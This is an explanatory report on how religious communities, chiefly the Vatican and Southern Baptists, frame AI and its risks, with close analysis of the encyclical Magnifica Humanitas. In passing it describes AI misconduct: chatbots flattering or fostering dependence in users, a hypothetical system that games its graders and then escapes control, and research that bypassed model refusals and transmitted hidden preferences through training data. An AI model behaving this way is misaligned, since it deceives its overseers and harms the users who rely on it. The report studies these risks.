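# How religious communities talk about AI, and how this affects public attitudes to its risks

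## What is a religious framing of AI, and how could it affect views of risk?

Religious bodies have published statements on artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2019, when more than 70 leaders signed an evangelical statement of principles. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress the Bible's authority, personal conversion and sharing the faith. The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC, 2025) counts the 2019 document as the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. The ERLC is the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, whose delegates passed their own resolution on AI in 2023. Two Vatican offices published a long doctrinal note on AI in January 2025, and Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter on AI and human dignity, in May 2026.

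The AI these leaders have in mind ranges from chatbots, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to hold conversations, to software that scores people's behavior or picks targets in war. Religious leaders speak to very large audiences, so a view of AI that took hold among churchgoers could change what voters fear and what they ask of governments. Finding out whether that happens requires clearly defined terms.

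### Framing

Framing means presenting a subject so that some of its features, causes and remedies stand out more than others. Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) lists four things people can do with a frame: define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. His example was American news during the Cold War. Journalists identified a foreign civil war as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side.

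Suppose a church puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about the Bible, and a preacher calls it a false god. The preacher is mostly talking about the people who use it, who have begun to confide in a machine and treat its answers as divine guidance, which the preacher considers idolatry. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) uses a version of this framing. It says that AI may seduce people more than the old idols did because it can speak, or seems to, and that those who worship it become enslaved to humanity's own work. If the problem is idolatry, the remedy is prayer, teaching and human company, and a new law would do little.

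A missionary may call the same chatbot a tool for mission, the work of spreading the faith. In this framing, the problem is that many people will never enter a church, and the remedy is wider use of the chatbot, with a pastor checking its answers for sound doctrine. A priest who cares about labor may focus instead on the parish secretary whose hours the church cut once the chatbot could answer the mail. He blames the employer's choice, calls it unjust and asks for bargaining, retraining or labor law.

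All three descriptions could be true at once. None of them addresses whether a much more capable successor to the chatbot might escape human control, so a congregation that hears only these three has no particular reason to consider that possibility. Entman argues that such omissions may guide an audience as much as what the speaker includes.

Entman's best-known evidence for the effect of framing is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the options as lives saved (200 saved for certain, or a one-third chance of saving all 600), 72 percent chose the certain option. When they described the same options as deaths (400 deaths for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody would die), only 22 percent did.

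That is a large swing, but it is a poor model for a sermon because the two wordings are logically the same, while "false god" and "threat to workers" draw attention to different facts. Entman cites a closer match from the political scientists Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock, who found that a majority of the American public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Even there, respondents saw only one frame, whereas believers also hear about AI from television, coworkers and the chatbots themselves, and have settled ideas of their own. Entman states that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences the audience.

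### Who speaks, and with what authority

The weight of a religious statement depends on who issued it and in what form. Catholics have the most elaborate system. InfoVaticana's *What types of pontifical documents are there?* (2025) ranks papal documents from the apostolic constitution down through the encyclical, the apostolic exhortation, the apostolic letter and the *motu proprio* (a decree on the pope's own initiative), with instructions and messages below these. Pope Leo issued *Magnifica Humanitas* as an encyclical, a papal letter that is among the most authoritative forms of Catholic teaching.

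In an instruction on the work of theologians, the Vatican (1990) set out how believers should respond to each degree of Church teaching. They owe faith to infallible teaching that something belongs to divine revelation, firm acceptance to teaching proposed "in a definitive way", and "religious submission of will and intellect" to ordinary teaching. This submission is less than faith but still an obligation. Catholic World Report's *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?* explains that an encyclical carries this obligation even when the pope is not speaking *ex cathedra*, the solemn mode in which he defines a doctrine infallibly.

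Not every sentence in an encyclical has the same force, though. The Catholic theologian Gaillardetz argues that readers of a papal document have to separate binding doctrine from the theological reflection around it. The 1990 instruction also acknowledges that Church authorities sometimes address questions with "contingent and conjectural elements", and that some of these interventions may have deficiencies. The claim that every person has a God-given dignity is firm teaching. A loyal Catholic has more room to question claims about how soon autonomous weapons will spread, or which agency should inspect AI companies.

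A Vatican doctrinal note such as *Antiqua et Nova* ranks below an encyclical but above a sermon. Under a 1990 instruction from the Vatican's doctrine office, the office's documents share in the pope's ordinary teaching if he expressly approves them. Pope Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova* and ordered its publication. According to InfoVaticana, a papal sermon deserves respect and docility but does not require religious assent.

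Each Southern Baptist congregation, by contrast, governs itself. The Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions' *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings* warns that journalists from hierarchical churches may not realize this. A resolution at the annual meeting expresses the opinion of the delegates, whom Baptists call messengers. The Gospel Coalition's *What You Should Know About SBC Resolutions* explains that it binds no church and cannot direct any of the convention's agencies. The public still often takes it for the view of the whole denomination, so delegates fight hard over the wording. Richard Land, who led the ERLC from 1988 to 2013, said in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that resolutions bind nobody's conscience but are a serious indicator of where Southern Baptist consensus lies at a given time.

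An open letter has the least formal standing, since the signers speak only for themselves. The 2019 evangelical statement was an open letter from some 70 individuals, but it later helped to justify a vote by a denomination's delegates. The Southern Baptist Convention's *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* (2023) quoted it among its reasons and noted that the convention's own ERLC had led it.

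Pope Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is roughly 42,300 words long (Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish, 2026, *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity in his first encyclical*), and few lay Catholics will read that much. A ten-minute homily has far less formal authority but reaches everyone in the pews, so it may matter more for public opinion.

### Three kinds of risk

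People who say they worry about AI can mean quite different things, and someone may hold one of these worries strongly without the others.

Harm to faith and worship covers people treating AI as a god, prayers written by AI, and believers staying home with a screen instead of going to church. Southern Baptists raised a similar concern in a 2026 resolution on the importance of in-person church amid the growth of technology (Baptist Messenger, 2026).

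Present social harms are those that AI already causes, or could cause with roughly its current abilities, such as job losses, damage to children, surveillance and weapons. Much of *Antiqua et Nova* deals with these harms. It says that using AI for surveillance that exploits people or restricts their freedom is unjustifiable, and it repeats Francis's call for a ban on the use of weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention.

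Catastrophic risk is the danger that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Such a catastrophe could happen because people use AI to do terrible things, or because an AI system acts in ways that nobody intended and nobody can stop.

Some cases fit more than one category. A government that uses AI to track worshippers harms both society and religious life. The Vatican document moves from autonomous weapons to the survival of humanity within two paragraphs. Sorting cases by the scale of the harm helps. A drone that kills one family is a present social harm, while an automated war that kills hundreds of millions is a catastrophe, even if the hardware is much the same.

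Alignment, a technical idea that comes up constantly in arguments about AI catastrophe, is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. It is difficult because developers shape a modern system's behavior through training rather than writing it line by line. They adjust the system until its outputs score well, but it can score well for the wrong reasons. A chatbot trained on users' approval may learn to flatter them when it ought to correct them. A similar fault in a system that runs a power grid or a biology laboratory could kill people. Alignment also raises the question of whose values developers should aim at, and religious leaders have plenty to say about that. Even if developers solved alignment, a tyrant could still give an obedient system evil orders.

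Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every task. People can correct a faulty system as long as they understand what it is doing and can switch it off. They might lose both abilities with a superintelligent system, so a failure of alignment would matter much more. Many writers also use the term artificial general intelligence for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, which is a lower bar. People already discuss these systems in a religious tone, even in places where few go to church. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) describes "a theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley, where some expect AI to overcome death and others expect it to end civilization.

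### From a leader's words to a change in policy

For religious leaders to have changed AI policy through their followers, six things must have happened in order, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| A leader speaks | A dated text, and a reading of which kind of risk it covers |
| Followers hear | Surveys that ask who knows of the statement, with an invented statement mixed in to catch false claims; counts of sermons on the subject |
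| They trust the speaker | Questions about trust in this leader on technology, since trust on prayer may not carry over |
| Their view changes | Randomized experiments; interviews with the same people before and after |
| Groups organize | New members, money, staff or meetings after the statement, and organizers' accounts of why they joined |
| Policy moves | Drafts, votes and officials' records that changed after contact with the group |

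Fewer people remain at each step between hearing of a statement and being persuaded by it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a church's members hear of a statement, 60 percent of those trust the speaker on AI, and one in ten of those who trust the speaker changes their mind. Then 3 percent of the membership has been persuaded (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1), which an ordinary opinion poll could easily miss. The change might still matter if those few are the ones who write to legislators.

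When a bishop warns about AI and a poll finds that churchgoers worry about it, the most common mistake is to credit the bishop without checking whether he influenced them. There are at least three other explanations. Leaders and followers may both be drawing on an older belief, such as the Jewish and Christian teaching that human beings have a unique worth because God made them in his image. Members may influence leaders, as they are supposed to with Baptist resolutions, where delegates are there to express opinions they already hold. Or people may have chosen a church whose outlook suited them before anyone there mentioned AI. The Vatican recognized part of the problem in its 1990 instruction to theologians, which warned against equating the opinions of the faithful with the Church's sense of the faith, partly because modern media can sway believers too. A poll of Catholics therefore measures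 what Catholics think, which may have little to do with what the Church teaches.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a religious statement changed people's views. If support for regulating AI rose five points among both Catholics and everyone else after an encyclical, the encyclical probably had no effect beyond that of the news. A rise among Catholics alone would be stronger evidence that it had an effect.

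Randomized experiments can better separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the message. Researchers can show some people a warning about AI with the pope's name on it, others the same warning with no name, and others nothing at all. The difference in opinion between the two groups that read the warning is the messenger effect, the change caused by who delivers the message. The difference between the group that read the unsigned warning and the group that read nothing is the effect of the content. But the researchers show the warning to people who might never have come across it, so a positive result leaves the second link, hearing, untested.

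Religious arguments can also influence policy by reaching officials directly, without first persuading a congregation. *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on workers and industry, is the usual precedent for *Magnifica Humanitas*. Shafiabady and colleagues point out that the Australian judge H.B. Higgins drew on *Rerum Novarum* in 1907 when he set principles for a fair living wage. This is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between a papal text and a law, but it doesn't settle what Higgins would have decided without the encyclical, and his decision came 16 years after it.

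### Measuring religiosity

Religiosity is how religious a person is. Pollsters measure it by affiliation, attendance, prayer, belief or the importance people give to faith, and who counts as religious depends on the measure. For example, someone who was baptized Catholic but rarely goes to Mass is Catholic by affiliation but nearly secular by attendance.

Whether a survey measures religion by affiliation or by attendance can change what it finds. Suppose that 30 of 100 Christians attend church every week, and that 60 percent of these weekly attenders worry about AI, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Then 46 percent of all the Christians worry. If 46 percent of nonreligious people worry too, a pollster who asks only about affiliation will find no difference between the two groups, while one who asks about attendance will find a 14-point gap between weekly churchgoers and the nonreligious.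 Attendance is also better for studying religious leaders' influence, since people who never go to church rarely hear sermons. But respondents tend to overstate how often they go, and weekly attendance is a poor measure for religions that center on the home.

Surveys also define religious labels differently. Some pollsters count anyone who accepts the word "evangelical", while others count only people who agree with a list of doctrines, so the two groups only partly overlap. "Practicing Christian" is a survey category for Christians who attend church regularly and call their faith important, but one firm may require weekly attendance where another accepts monthly. American churchgoers are, on average, older and more Republican than people who never attend, and both age and party can affect how someone feels about new technology and government regulation. An analyst has to compare churchgoers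 with non-attenders of the same age, education and politics before attributing a difference to religion.

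## What has the Vatican said about AI?

In 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican body that studies bioethics, issued a pledge called the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Its principles include transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality and reliability, according to Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024). IBM, Microsoft and Cisco signed the pledge (AFP, 2024). A company can agree that AI should be transparent without changing its products, so the signatures are little evidence that it changed anyone's conduct.

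The Vatican then took the pledge to other religions, and Jewish and Muslim leaders signed alongside Christians in 2023. In July 2024 the academy and its partners from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Israel held a two-day forum in Hiroshima. Eleven religions took part and there were sixteen new signatories, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). Despite the city's association with technology and mass death, Religion News Service (2024) found the participants more interested in what AI could contribute to ethics and peace than in its apocalyptic threat.

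In his message for the World Day of Peace on January 1, 2024, Pope Francis urged governments to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. A treaty would impose duties on states, which the Rome Call cannot do. That June he told the leaders of the G7 countries that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. His request to the religious leaders in Hiroshima was milder. In a letter quoted in USCCB's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024), he invited them to show that they were united in seeking "a proactive commitment to protect human dignity".

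*Antiqua et Nova*, the doctrinal note of January 2025, brought these scattered statements together into one argument about what intelligence is. According to LaPresse's *AI is an opportunity but it cannot replace human relationships* (2025), the note accepts that AI can perform some tasks incredibly fast, but holds that it cannot replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. The Vatican asks people to judge each use of AI by whether it promotes human dignity and the common good. It also asks for a response at every level of society, following the principle of subsidiarity, which holds that decisions belong with the smallest community able to make them well.

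*Antiqua et Nova* mostly asks whether a given use of AI is good. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV also asks who builds the technology and who decides what it is for. He signed the encyclical on May 15, 2026, which the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) identifies as the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and published it ten days later. Boston College's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a collection of faculty responses, describes his decision to present it in person as unprecedented. Theologians and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined him on the stage.

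### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo opens with two building projects from the Bible (paragraphs 7 to 10). In Genesis 11, people who share one language start building the Tower of Babel to reach heaven, and God confuses their speech and scatters them. In the Book of Nehemiah, a Jewish leader returns from exile and gathers the people of Jerusalem to rebuild its ruined walls. Leo uses Babel to represent technology that people build out of pride and the desire for power, and Jerusalem to represent a project built through "the shared responsibility of all".

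Both stories are about construction, so Leo can condemn the way companies develop AI without condemning AI itself. In Entman's terms, the frame defines the problem as a few people building for their own glory, and the remedy as including everyone else in the work. Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026) shows theologians adopting this frame. Francis Clooney, a Jesuit, summed up the encyclical as a choice between Babel and care for our earthly home. Raúl Zegarra called Leo's voice prophetic in the biblical sense, because Leo denounces evil while announcing hope.

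The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *RTMH*, a paragraph-by-paragraph summary, that Leo had reversed the Babel story. In Genesis, God stops the builders because they cooperate so well that nothing would be impossible for them, so the story is an odd choice for a lesson about including more people. Readers told him that Leo was probably relying on Augustine, whose *City of God* contrasts a city founded on self-love with one founded on the love of God. Mowshowitz accepted this, and it does make sense of the metaphor, but he still wondered which way of building actually works. There is a practical reason to doubt that AI can be built as a shared project. Nehemiah's neighbors could each take a section of wall, but Sam Ransbotham, a professor of business analytics, says in the Boston College collection that only a handful of corporate labs can afford the computing power for basic AI research.

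Leo calls the mentality of Babel the "technocratic paradigm", a phrase he takes from Francis. It means letting efficiency, control and profit alone determine personal, social and economic decisions. In paragraphs 92 to 96, he argues that new technology gives people power, and that technical progress without moral progress will turn against them, as Paul VI warned in 1970. He says private companies now hold much of that power, which states once held, and exercise it out of public view. He concludes that Catholic teaching has to supply criteria for judging new technologies by whether they serve everyone.

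Mowshowitz rightly complains that nothing in these paragraphs distinguishes AI from any other technology. The same five paragraphs could describe railways or television, and Leo doesn't mention what is peculiar to AI until paragraph 98. His diagnosis therefore won't go out of date with the next model, but it also doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

### What Leo thinks AI is

In paragraph 98, Leo begins his account of AI by acknowledging that anything he writes about it may quickly become outdated and that nobody, including its designers, fully understands how it works. He describes current systems as more "cultivated" than "built". Developers set up a training process and the system's abilities grow within it, so its internal representations and computations remain largely unknown. He asks for more scientific research and for moral and spiritual discernment. His description of the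 technology is accurate, and this lack of understanding also makes alignment difficult.

In paragraph 99 he is much surer of himself. His reasoning has three steps:

1. Human understanding grows out of a life. People have bodies, feel joy and pain, love, work, make mistakes and forgive each other.
2. AI systems have no such life. What developers call learning is a statistical adaptation to data and feedback.
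3. AI systems therefore imitate understanding without having it, and they have no moral conscience.

The conclusion follows if understanding requires the kind of life described in the first step. But many people would say that a student understands a theorem if she can explain it, apply it to a new problem and spot a faulty proof, whatever she feels about it. Someone who uses "understands" this way can accept the second step and reject the third. Paragraph 99 therefore puts no limit on what AI will be able to do, and Leo grants in the same passage that these systems often exceed human intelligence in speed and computing capacity.

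The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, sees a clear tension between the two paragraphs, though not quite a contradiction. Leo can know that a chatbot has no body or childhood without looking inside it, but he also writes that AI systems "do not undergo experiences", just after conceding that nobody knows what their internal processes amount to. Haggstrom answers the objection "it is only statistics" with the usual reply that a brain is only atoms and yet produces intelligence. He thinks Leo has a coherent answer to this that secular skeptics lack, because Catholics believe that people have souls as well as brains. Leo does not spell out that argument in paragraph 99, which is why Mowshowitz calls the passage assertion without evidence.

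Leo teaches in his second chapter that people never have to earn their worth, so a machine that outperformed them at everything would not reduce it. His defence of human dignity therefore does not need paragraph 99. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, the Oxford philosopher Harcourt reaches a similar conclusion without theology. He argues that people matter to one another in ways that have nothing to do with cognitive power. They give each other names and treat even the dead with solemnity, he says, whereas a robot that has stopped working is rubbish.

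The denial matters more in Leo's discussion of weapons. He relies on the reasoning that if an AI system cannot judge good and evil or bear responsibility, then letting it make a decision about someone's life leaves nobody responsible.

### Design and responsibility

In paragraph 104, Leo rejects the common view that technology is neutral and that only its use is good or bad. He argues that a designer who decides what a system will measure, reward or ignore has already made moral choices before anyone switches it on. Clooney, who admires Leo, calls AI "another tool to be employed for the good of all", which is close to the view that Leo rejects. The theologian Rowlands (2026), speaking at the launch, was closer to Leo's position. She said that today's technologies are tools but that they "carry cultures and bear moral architectures", much like the languages they learn from.

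From this Leo concludes in paragraph 105 that someone must answer for an AI system at every stage, and that people must be able to challenge its decisions. Mowshowitz thinks this is impossible and amounts to a ban, because no one can fully explain what goes on inside such a system. That seems too strong. A hospital can answer for choosing a diagnostic system, testing it and acting on its output, even if no one there can trace how it reached a particular result. But this gives a patient only part of what Leo seems to want, because she could get compensation or a second opinion without learning the reason for the result.

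### Who chooses the values?

In the National Catholic Register's *'A Hopeful Document'*, Steven Umbrello, a philosopher of technology, calls paragraph 107 the encyclical's most original contribution. In that paragraph, Leo asks who chooses the values that AI is aligned with. He writes that calling for moral machines is not enough without "the possibility of openly discussing the ethical frameworks involved" and holding them to shared standards of social justice. Otherwise, he warns, those in charge of the technology will build their private moral views into it as an "invisible infrastructure". He asks for political involvement that can slow things down while communities can still take part.

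Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, reconstructs the argument as three premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

1. Every AI system embodies some moral outlook, through what it refuses, recommends, classifies and optimizes.
2. Whoever controls the training determines that outlook.
3. If the public has no say in it, the outlook of a small group becomes the moral background of public life.
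4. Alignment is therefore necessary but insufficient, even when the technique works perfectly.

The first premise is hard to deny in the case of chatbots. Suppose a woman asks one whether to move her father, who has dementia, into a nursing home. It might focus on her exhaustion, what she owes him, or the cost, or it might decline to advise her. Each of these responses favors some values over others.

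Paragraph 98 weakens the second premise. If developers cultivate systems they don't fully understand, they choose which values to aim for but may get others. Umbrello himself cites evidence of this. In a 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues had a model that preferred owls generate only number sequences. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, and filtering out mentions of owls did not prevent this. In 2026, Kazemi and colleagues bypassed seven models' refusals to give harmful answers by disabling a single artificial neuron in each.

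Umbrello presents these results as the AI industry's own confirmation of Leo's argument. They are better evidence that alignment can fail technically, which he insists the argument does not depend on. The item on his list closest to Leo's concern is from Favaro and Clark of the Anthropic Institute, who reported that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged. Umbrello infers that decisions about AI are passing to fewer and fewer people. Leo's argument still holds if the second premise says only that those who control training have far more influence over a system's values than anyone else.

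Whether the third premise holds depends on how many AI systems people can choose from. If two or three chatbots dominate, a few companies' views could shape what a billion people take for common sense, whereas no single outlook would be the default if there were hundreds of different ones. Harcourt prefers having many systems. He points out that people might reach a consensus on something bad or trivial, and that disagreement about the best way to live may be good in itself. He would organize the AI industry so that no set of voices drowns out the rest, and he notes that Leo also opposes concentrated power. The drawback is that some of those systems would have ugly values, and nobody could correct them.

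Leo also requires that people discuss the values openly and that the values meet standards of social justice. These conditions can conflict. Earlier in the encyclical he calls euthanasia gravely wrong. If a country held a fair debate and voted for an AI assistant that helps patients arrange euthanasia, it would meet the first condition, but Leo would still say it had chosen badly. He wants the public to have a voice but not the final word on right and wrong. Citizens who disagree with his standards may reasonably ask who decided that these standards were shared.

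Two critics object to the remedy on more political grounds. Mowshowitz observes that Leo never asks for a democratic choice of values, only for a process in which communities can ask questions and slow things down, and he expects designated interest groups to capture that process. The pro-market writer Magatte, in *The Pope Is Right About AI*, accepts the warning about morality determined by a few and applies it to regulators, who are also few. Paragraphs 109 to 111 partly answer these objections. ICLRS's *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem* (2026) reads them together with paragraph 107, as applying subsidiarity to AI. Under this principle, communities should be able to make choices and corrections themselves, as well as oversee a system after the fact. For example, a school district that can adjust its own tutoring software doesn't depend on a distant regulator's judgment. But Leo also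 wants international rules for AI, and he doesn't say which decisions belong at which level.

The most serious objection to paragraph 107 is that shared deliberation does not make a system controllable. Suppose a citizens' assembly with members from every country spends a year agreeing on a set of values, and a developer trains a powerful system on them in good faith. The system scores well in every test because training has rewarded answers that look right to the people grading them. Once in use, it pursues other goals and is out of control, even though the values were chosen legitimately.

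| | The system pursues the values chosen for it | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people choose the values** | The danger Leo describes in paragraph 107 | Nobody chose the result, and the public had no say |
| **The public chooses the values** | What Leo hopes for | A fair process with an uncontrolled system |

Paragraph 107 argues for moving from the top row to the bottom row. Technical alignment moves a system from the right column to the left, and neither move can replace the other.

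In Leo's defense, a slower pace could plausibly also give researchers time to work on control, and open discussion could let outsiders catch mistakes that a company had missed. Leo calls for more research in paragraph 98, but he doesn't make these arguments himself. Haggstrom, who thinks the danger of losing control is real, still warmly praises paragraph 107 for warning about concentrated power and insisting that politics must be able to slow AI development.

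Haggstrom also thinks it very likely that an AI system, probably Claude, generated large parts of the encyclical, in which the pope warns about the moral influence of AI companies. He cites analyses by two other writers.

### Slowing down and disarming

In paragraph 106, Leo writes that slowing the spread of AI is "an exercise of responsible care for the human family", not opposition to progress. He says a society needs robust law, independent oversight and informed users, among other things, to avoid government by technicians. The passage is mainly about adoption. A hospital or school that waits two years to install a system gains time to train staff and write rules, but its delay does not slow the companies training the next system.

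In paragraph 110, which is about those companies, Leo asks the world to "disarm" AI. He wants to free it from the mentality of armed competition, both in weapons and in the commercial race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets. Zegarra saw an arms race already under way when the US government shut down access to two Anthropic models because of their hacking abilities.

Appeals to conscience have trouble stopping a race between companies, which Ransbotham describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both be safer if both slowed down, but each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both speed up. Even companies that agree on safety principles, he says, face commercial pressure to abandon them. Changing the mentality of one chief executive would mostly let another take the lead. A solution needs an agreement that the parties can check, and Umbrello notes that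 the Anthropic Institute supports a coordinated slowdown only if it can be verified, which would require methods that do not yet exist.

Leo has since begun to address this problem. Wysocki's *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* (2026) pointed out that Leo had been talking about a pause in AI development long before the idea became a public controversy in September 2026. On October 30, he told a Vatican gathering of AI researchers that the "most urgent" challenge was to find international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). That is close to Francis's proposal of a treaty, and more specific than anything in paragraph 106.

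### Limits, work and weapons

Part of Leo's disagreement with Silicon Valley is about human nature. Transhumanists hope to enhance people with technology, and posthumanists expect to merge them with machines. Starting at paragraph 115, Leo objects that both groups treat illness, old age and vulnerability as defects to correct, when people often flourish through their limits. He argues that weakness teaches compassion and opens a person to God, and that Christians believe only God can make someone more than human. He accepts that relieving suffering is wise.

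Leo's other objection is that if people can be improved, some will count for more than others. This fits badly with his own teaching that dignity doesn't come from abilities, which implies that someone with an enhanced memory would have the same dignity as everyone else. The fear makes sense as a prediction that enhanced people would look down on the rest, and that the rest would be poor. The line between healing and enhancing is also hard to draw, since a vaccine gives healthy people resistance they did not have naturally.

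Leo follows his namesake closely on jobs. He believes work gives people dignity, so cash payments are for emergencies and cannot replace it. He wants companies to protect employment before they automate, and states to steer investment toward the poor. He welcomes the automation of menial tasks and admits that not every existing job can survive. Critics who agree on little else found his treatment of jobs thin. Haggstrom says that Leo never weighs lost jobs against the prosperity that automation has brought for two centuries, or asks whether society has to revolve around wages at all. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) argues that his remedy of retraining suits a small rise in unemployment but would be useless against the mass job losses that AI companies are aiming for.

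The most concrete passage on labor, paragraph 173, describes the workers who label data and filter out disturbing material so that AI systems can function. Umbrello says that they are mostly young women in poorer countries, who may spend hours looking at such material for very little pay. Leo discusses this work alongside slavery, and he apologizes for the Church's part in slavery. Two fifteenth-century popes supported the enslavement of non-Christians, and no pope condemned slavery without reservation until 1888. That delay gives him a reason to speak early about AI.

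His demands on war are the firmest in the encyclical. He rules out leaving lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to AI systems. A specific person must be responsible for each such decision, and investigators must be able to reconstruct how it was made. He also wants an international agreement to restrain the arms race in military technology. The ban rests on the claim in paragraph 99 that AI cannot judge good and evil, since a system that cannot do so cannot weigh the value of a life. But even a reader who thinks that AI does understand could accept the ban for the sake of accountability, because a court can try a commander but not a drone.

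### How Catholic social teaching selects the harms

Popes since 1891 have developed a body of doctrine on society and the economy, known as Catholic social teaching. Leo XIV spends most of his first two chapters on it before he turns to AI, and his list of dangers draws on the principles he reviews there.

| Principle | What it means | What Leo applies it to |
|---|---|---|
| Common good | Society should let all its members reach fulfillment | AI monopolies; disinformation, because truth is itself a common good |
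| Universal destination of goods | The earth's resources are for everyone, and private property must serve that end | Patents, algorithms, platforms and data in a few hands |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions belong with the smallest community able to take them well | Technology companies that set the terms of daily life |
| Solidarity | People are responsible for one another | Hidden and exploited workers |
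| Social justice | A society is measured by how it treats its poorest members | Algorithms that decide who deserves help |

These principles are all about how people treat other people. A reader trained on them will look for people with too much power and people harmed by it, and there are many of both in AI. For example, Leo regards truth as a common good that people build together, rather than treating false information as a technical defect to be fixed with more accurate models. He therefore worries about who controls the platforms and asks for transparency about how their algorithms select what people see. A danger that nobody intends or profits from has no obvious place in this framework, and the encyclical doesn't discuss superintelligence.

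A rival explanation comes from the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz, who thinks the encyclical sounds like Western universities and nonprofits. The Transformer reviewer compares parts of it to an AI ethics paper from 2022, with its attention to biased algorithms and water use. *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, a review in the conservative Christian journal *First Things*, likewise finds that the specific harms Leo names are the familiar concerns of the progressive left.

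Pope Leo's main subjects probably come from Catholic social teaching, and many of his examples from the academic literature on AI. Popes defended workers in 1891 and warned about concentrated economic power in 1931, long before anyone wrote about AI ethics, so his concerns about labor and monopoly plainly come from the Catholic tradition. So do the value of human limits and the central place of the family, which few secular AI ethicists would have included. Algorithmic bias, data "colonialism" and data centers' water use look more like borrowings, though Leo easily connects them to Catholic principles.

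Most of the theologians who commented recognized the method and approved of it. Andrea Vicini, who chairs the theology department at Boston College, called it profoundly Catholic to judge AI within a full account of human life and social doctrine. Michael McCarthy, a dean there, and Clooney both remarked, without complaint, on how little the encyclical contains about AI as such. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, described the encyclical in the journal *Nature* as a diagnosis of "who governs AI and on whose behalf", according to Zeale's *Pope Leo's encyclical deserves serious attention from the scientific community*. Anna Su, writing in The Immanent Frame, thought Leo had lent legitimacy to critics of the industry outside the Church as well, by recasting the risks of AI in terms of human dignity and the common good.

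The *First Things* reviewer is the main dissenter among the religious commentators, and objects that the encyclical's social teaching pays too little attention to the harm chatbots can do to their users. The reviewer welcomes paragraph 99 as an anchor for pastors. But Leo writes in paragraph 100 that an artificial imitation of empathy, friendship or even love can be "at times genuinely helpful", which the reviewer calls incredibly damaging. The reviewer argues that flattering chatbots have drawn people into emotional dependence, psychosis and suicide, and that a pope should have told the faithful so plainly. Leo does warn in the same paragraph that such systems can create an illusion of relationship and weaken the desire for human company. The reviewer wanted that warning at the center of the encyclical, and suspects that Leo did not put it there because of his attachment to patient dialogue,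 with Silicon Valley as much as within the Church.

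## Does Catholic teaching address superintelligence and catastrophic risk?

Leo never uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He also doesn't mention biological weapons, which many AI researchers fear AI will help someone make. He writes about autonomous weapons and the race between companies, but not about a system that its makers cannot control. Other Catholic texts do raise these subjects, including two that the Vatican published before the encyclical.

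### What other Catholic texts contain

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* defines AGI in paragraph 9 as a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It reports that some people expect AGI to become superintelligent, and that others fear it could "eclipse the human person". Paragraph 104 mentions AGI again but soon turns to people who look to AI for meaning, and then to idolatry.

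The phrase "existential risk" appears only in paragraph 101, in the part on war. The Vatican argues that it is a small step from a machine that kills one target precisely to one that destroys on a large scale. Some researchers therefore fear that such technology could act in ways that threaten whole regions or the survival of humanity. The Vatican says this danger "demands serious attention", but in the next paragraph it calls these risks theoretical and the misuse of AI by malicious people more pressing. It then asks for a clear stand against every application of technology that inherently threatens human life, which could include engineered viruses as well as armed drones.

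The Vatican never connects AGI with existential risk. It warns that weapons could destroy humanity and that general intelligence could become a false god, but neither warning would quite apply if a laboratory built AGI for medical research and lost control of it.

*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* comes closer. The International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, published this study of human nature in March 2026 with Leo's approval. In paragraph 38 it warns that AGI could have consequences that "risk escaping human control". It describes people gradually letting some of their own abilities weaken, then asking AI to manage the problems that AI has created, until they can no longer reverse the process. The commission also criticizes the race toward AGI for a lack of caution, though it describes the goal as "still far off".

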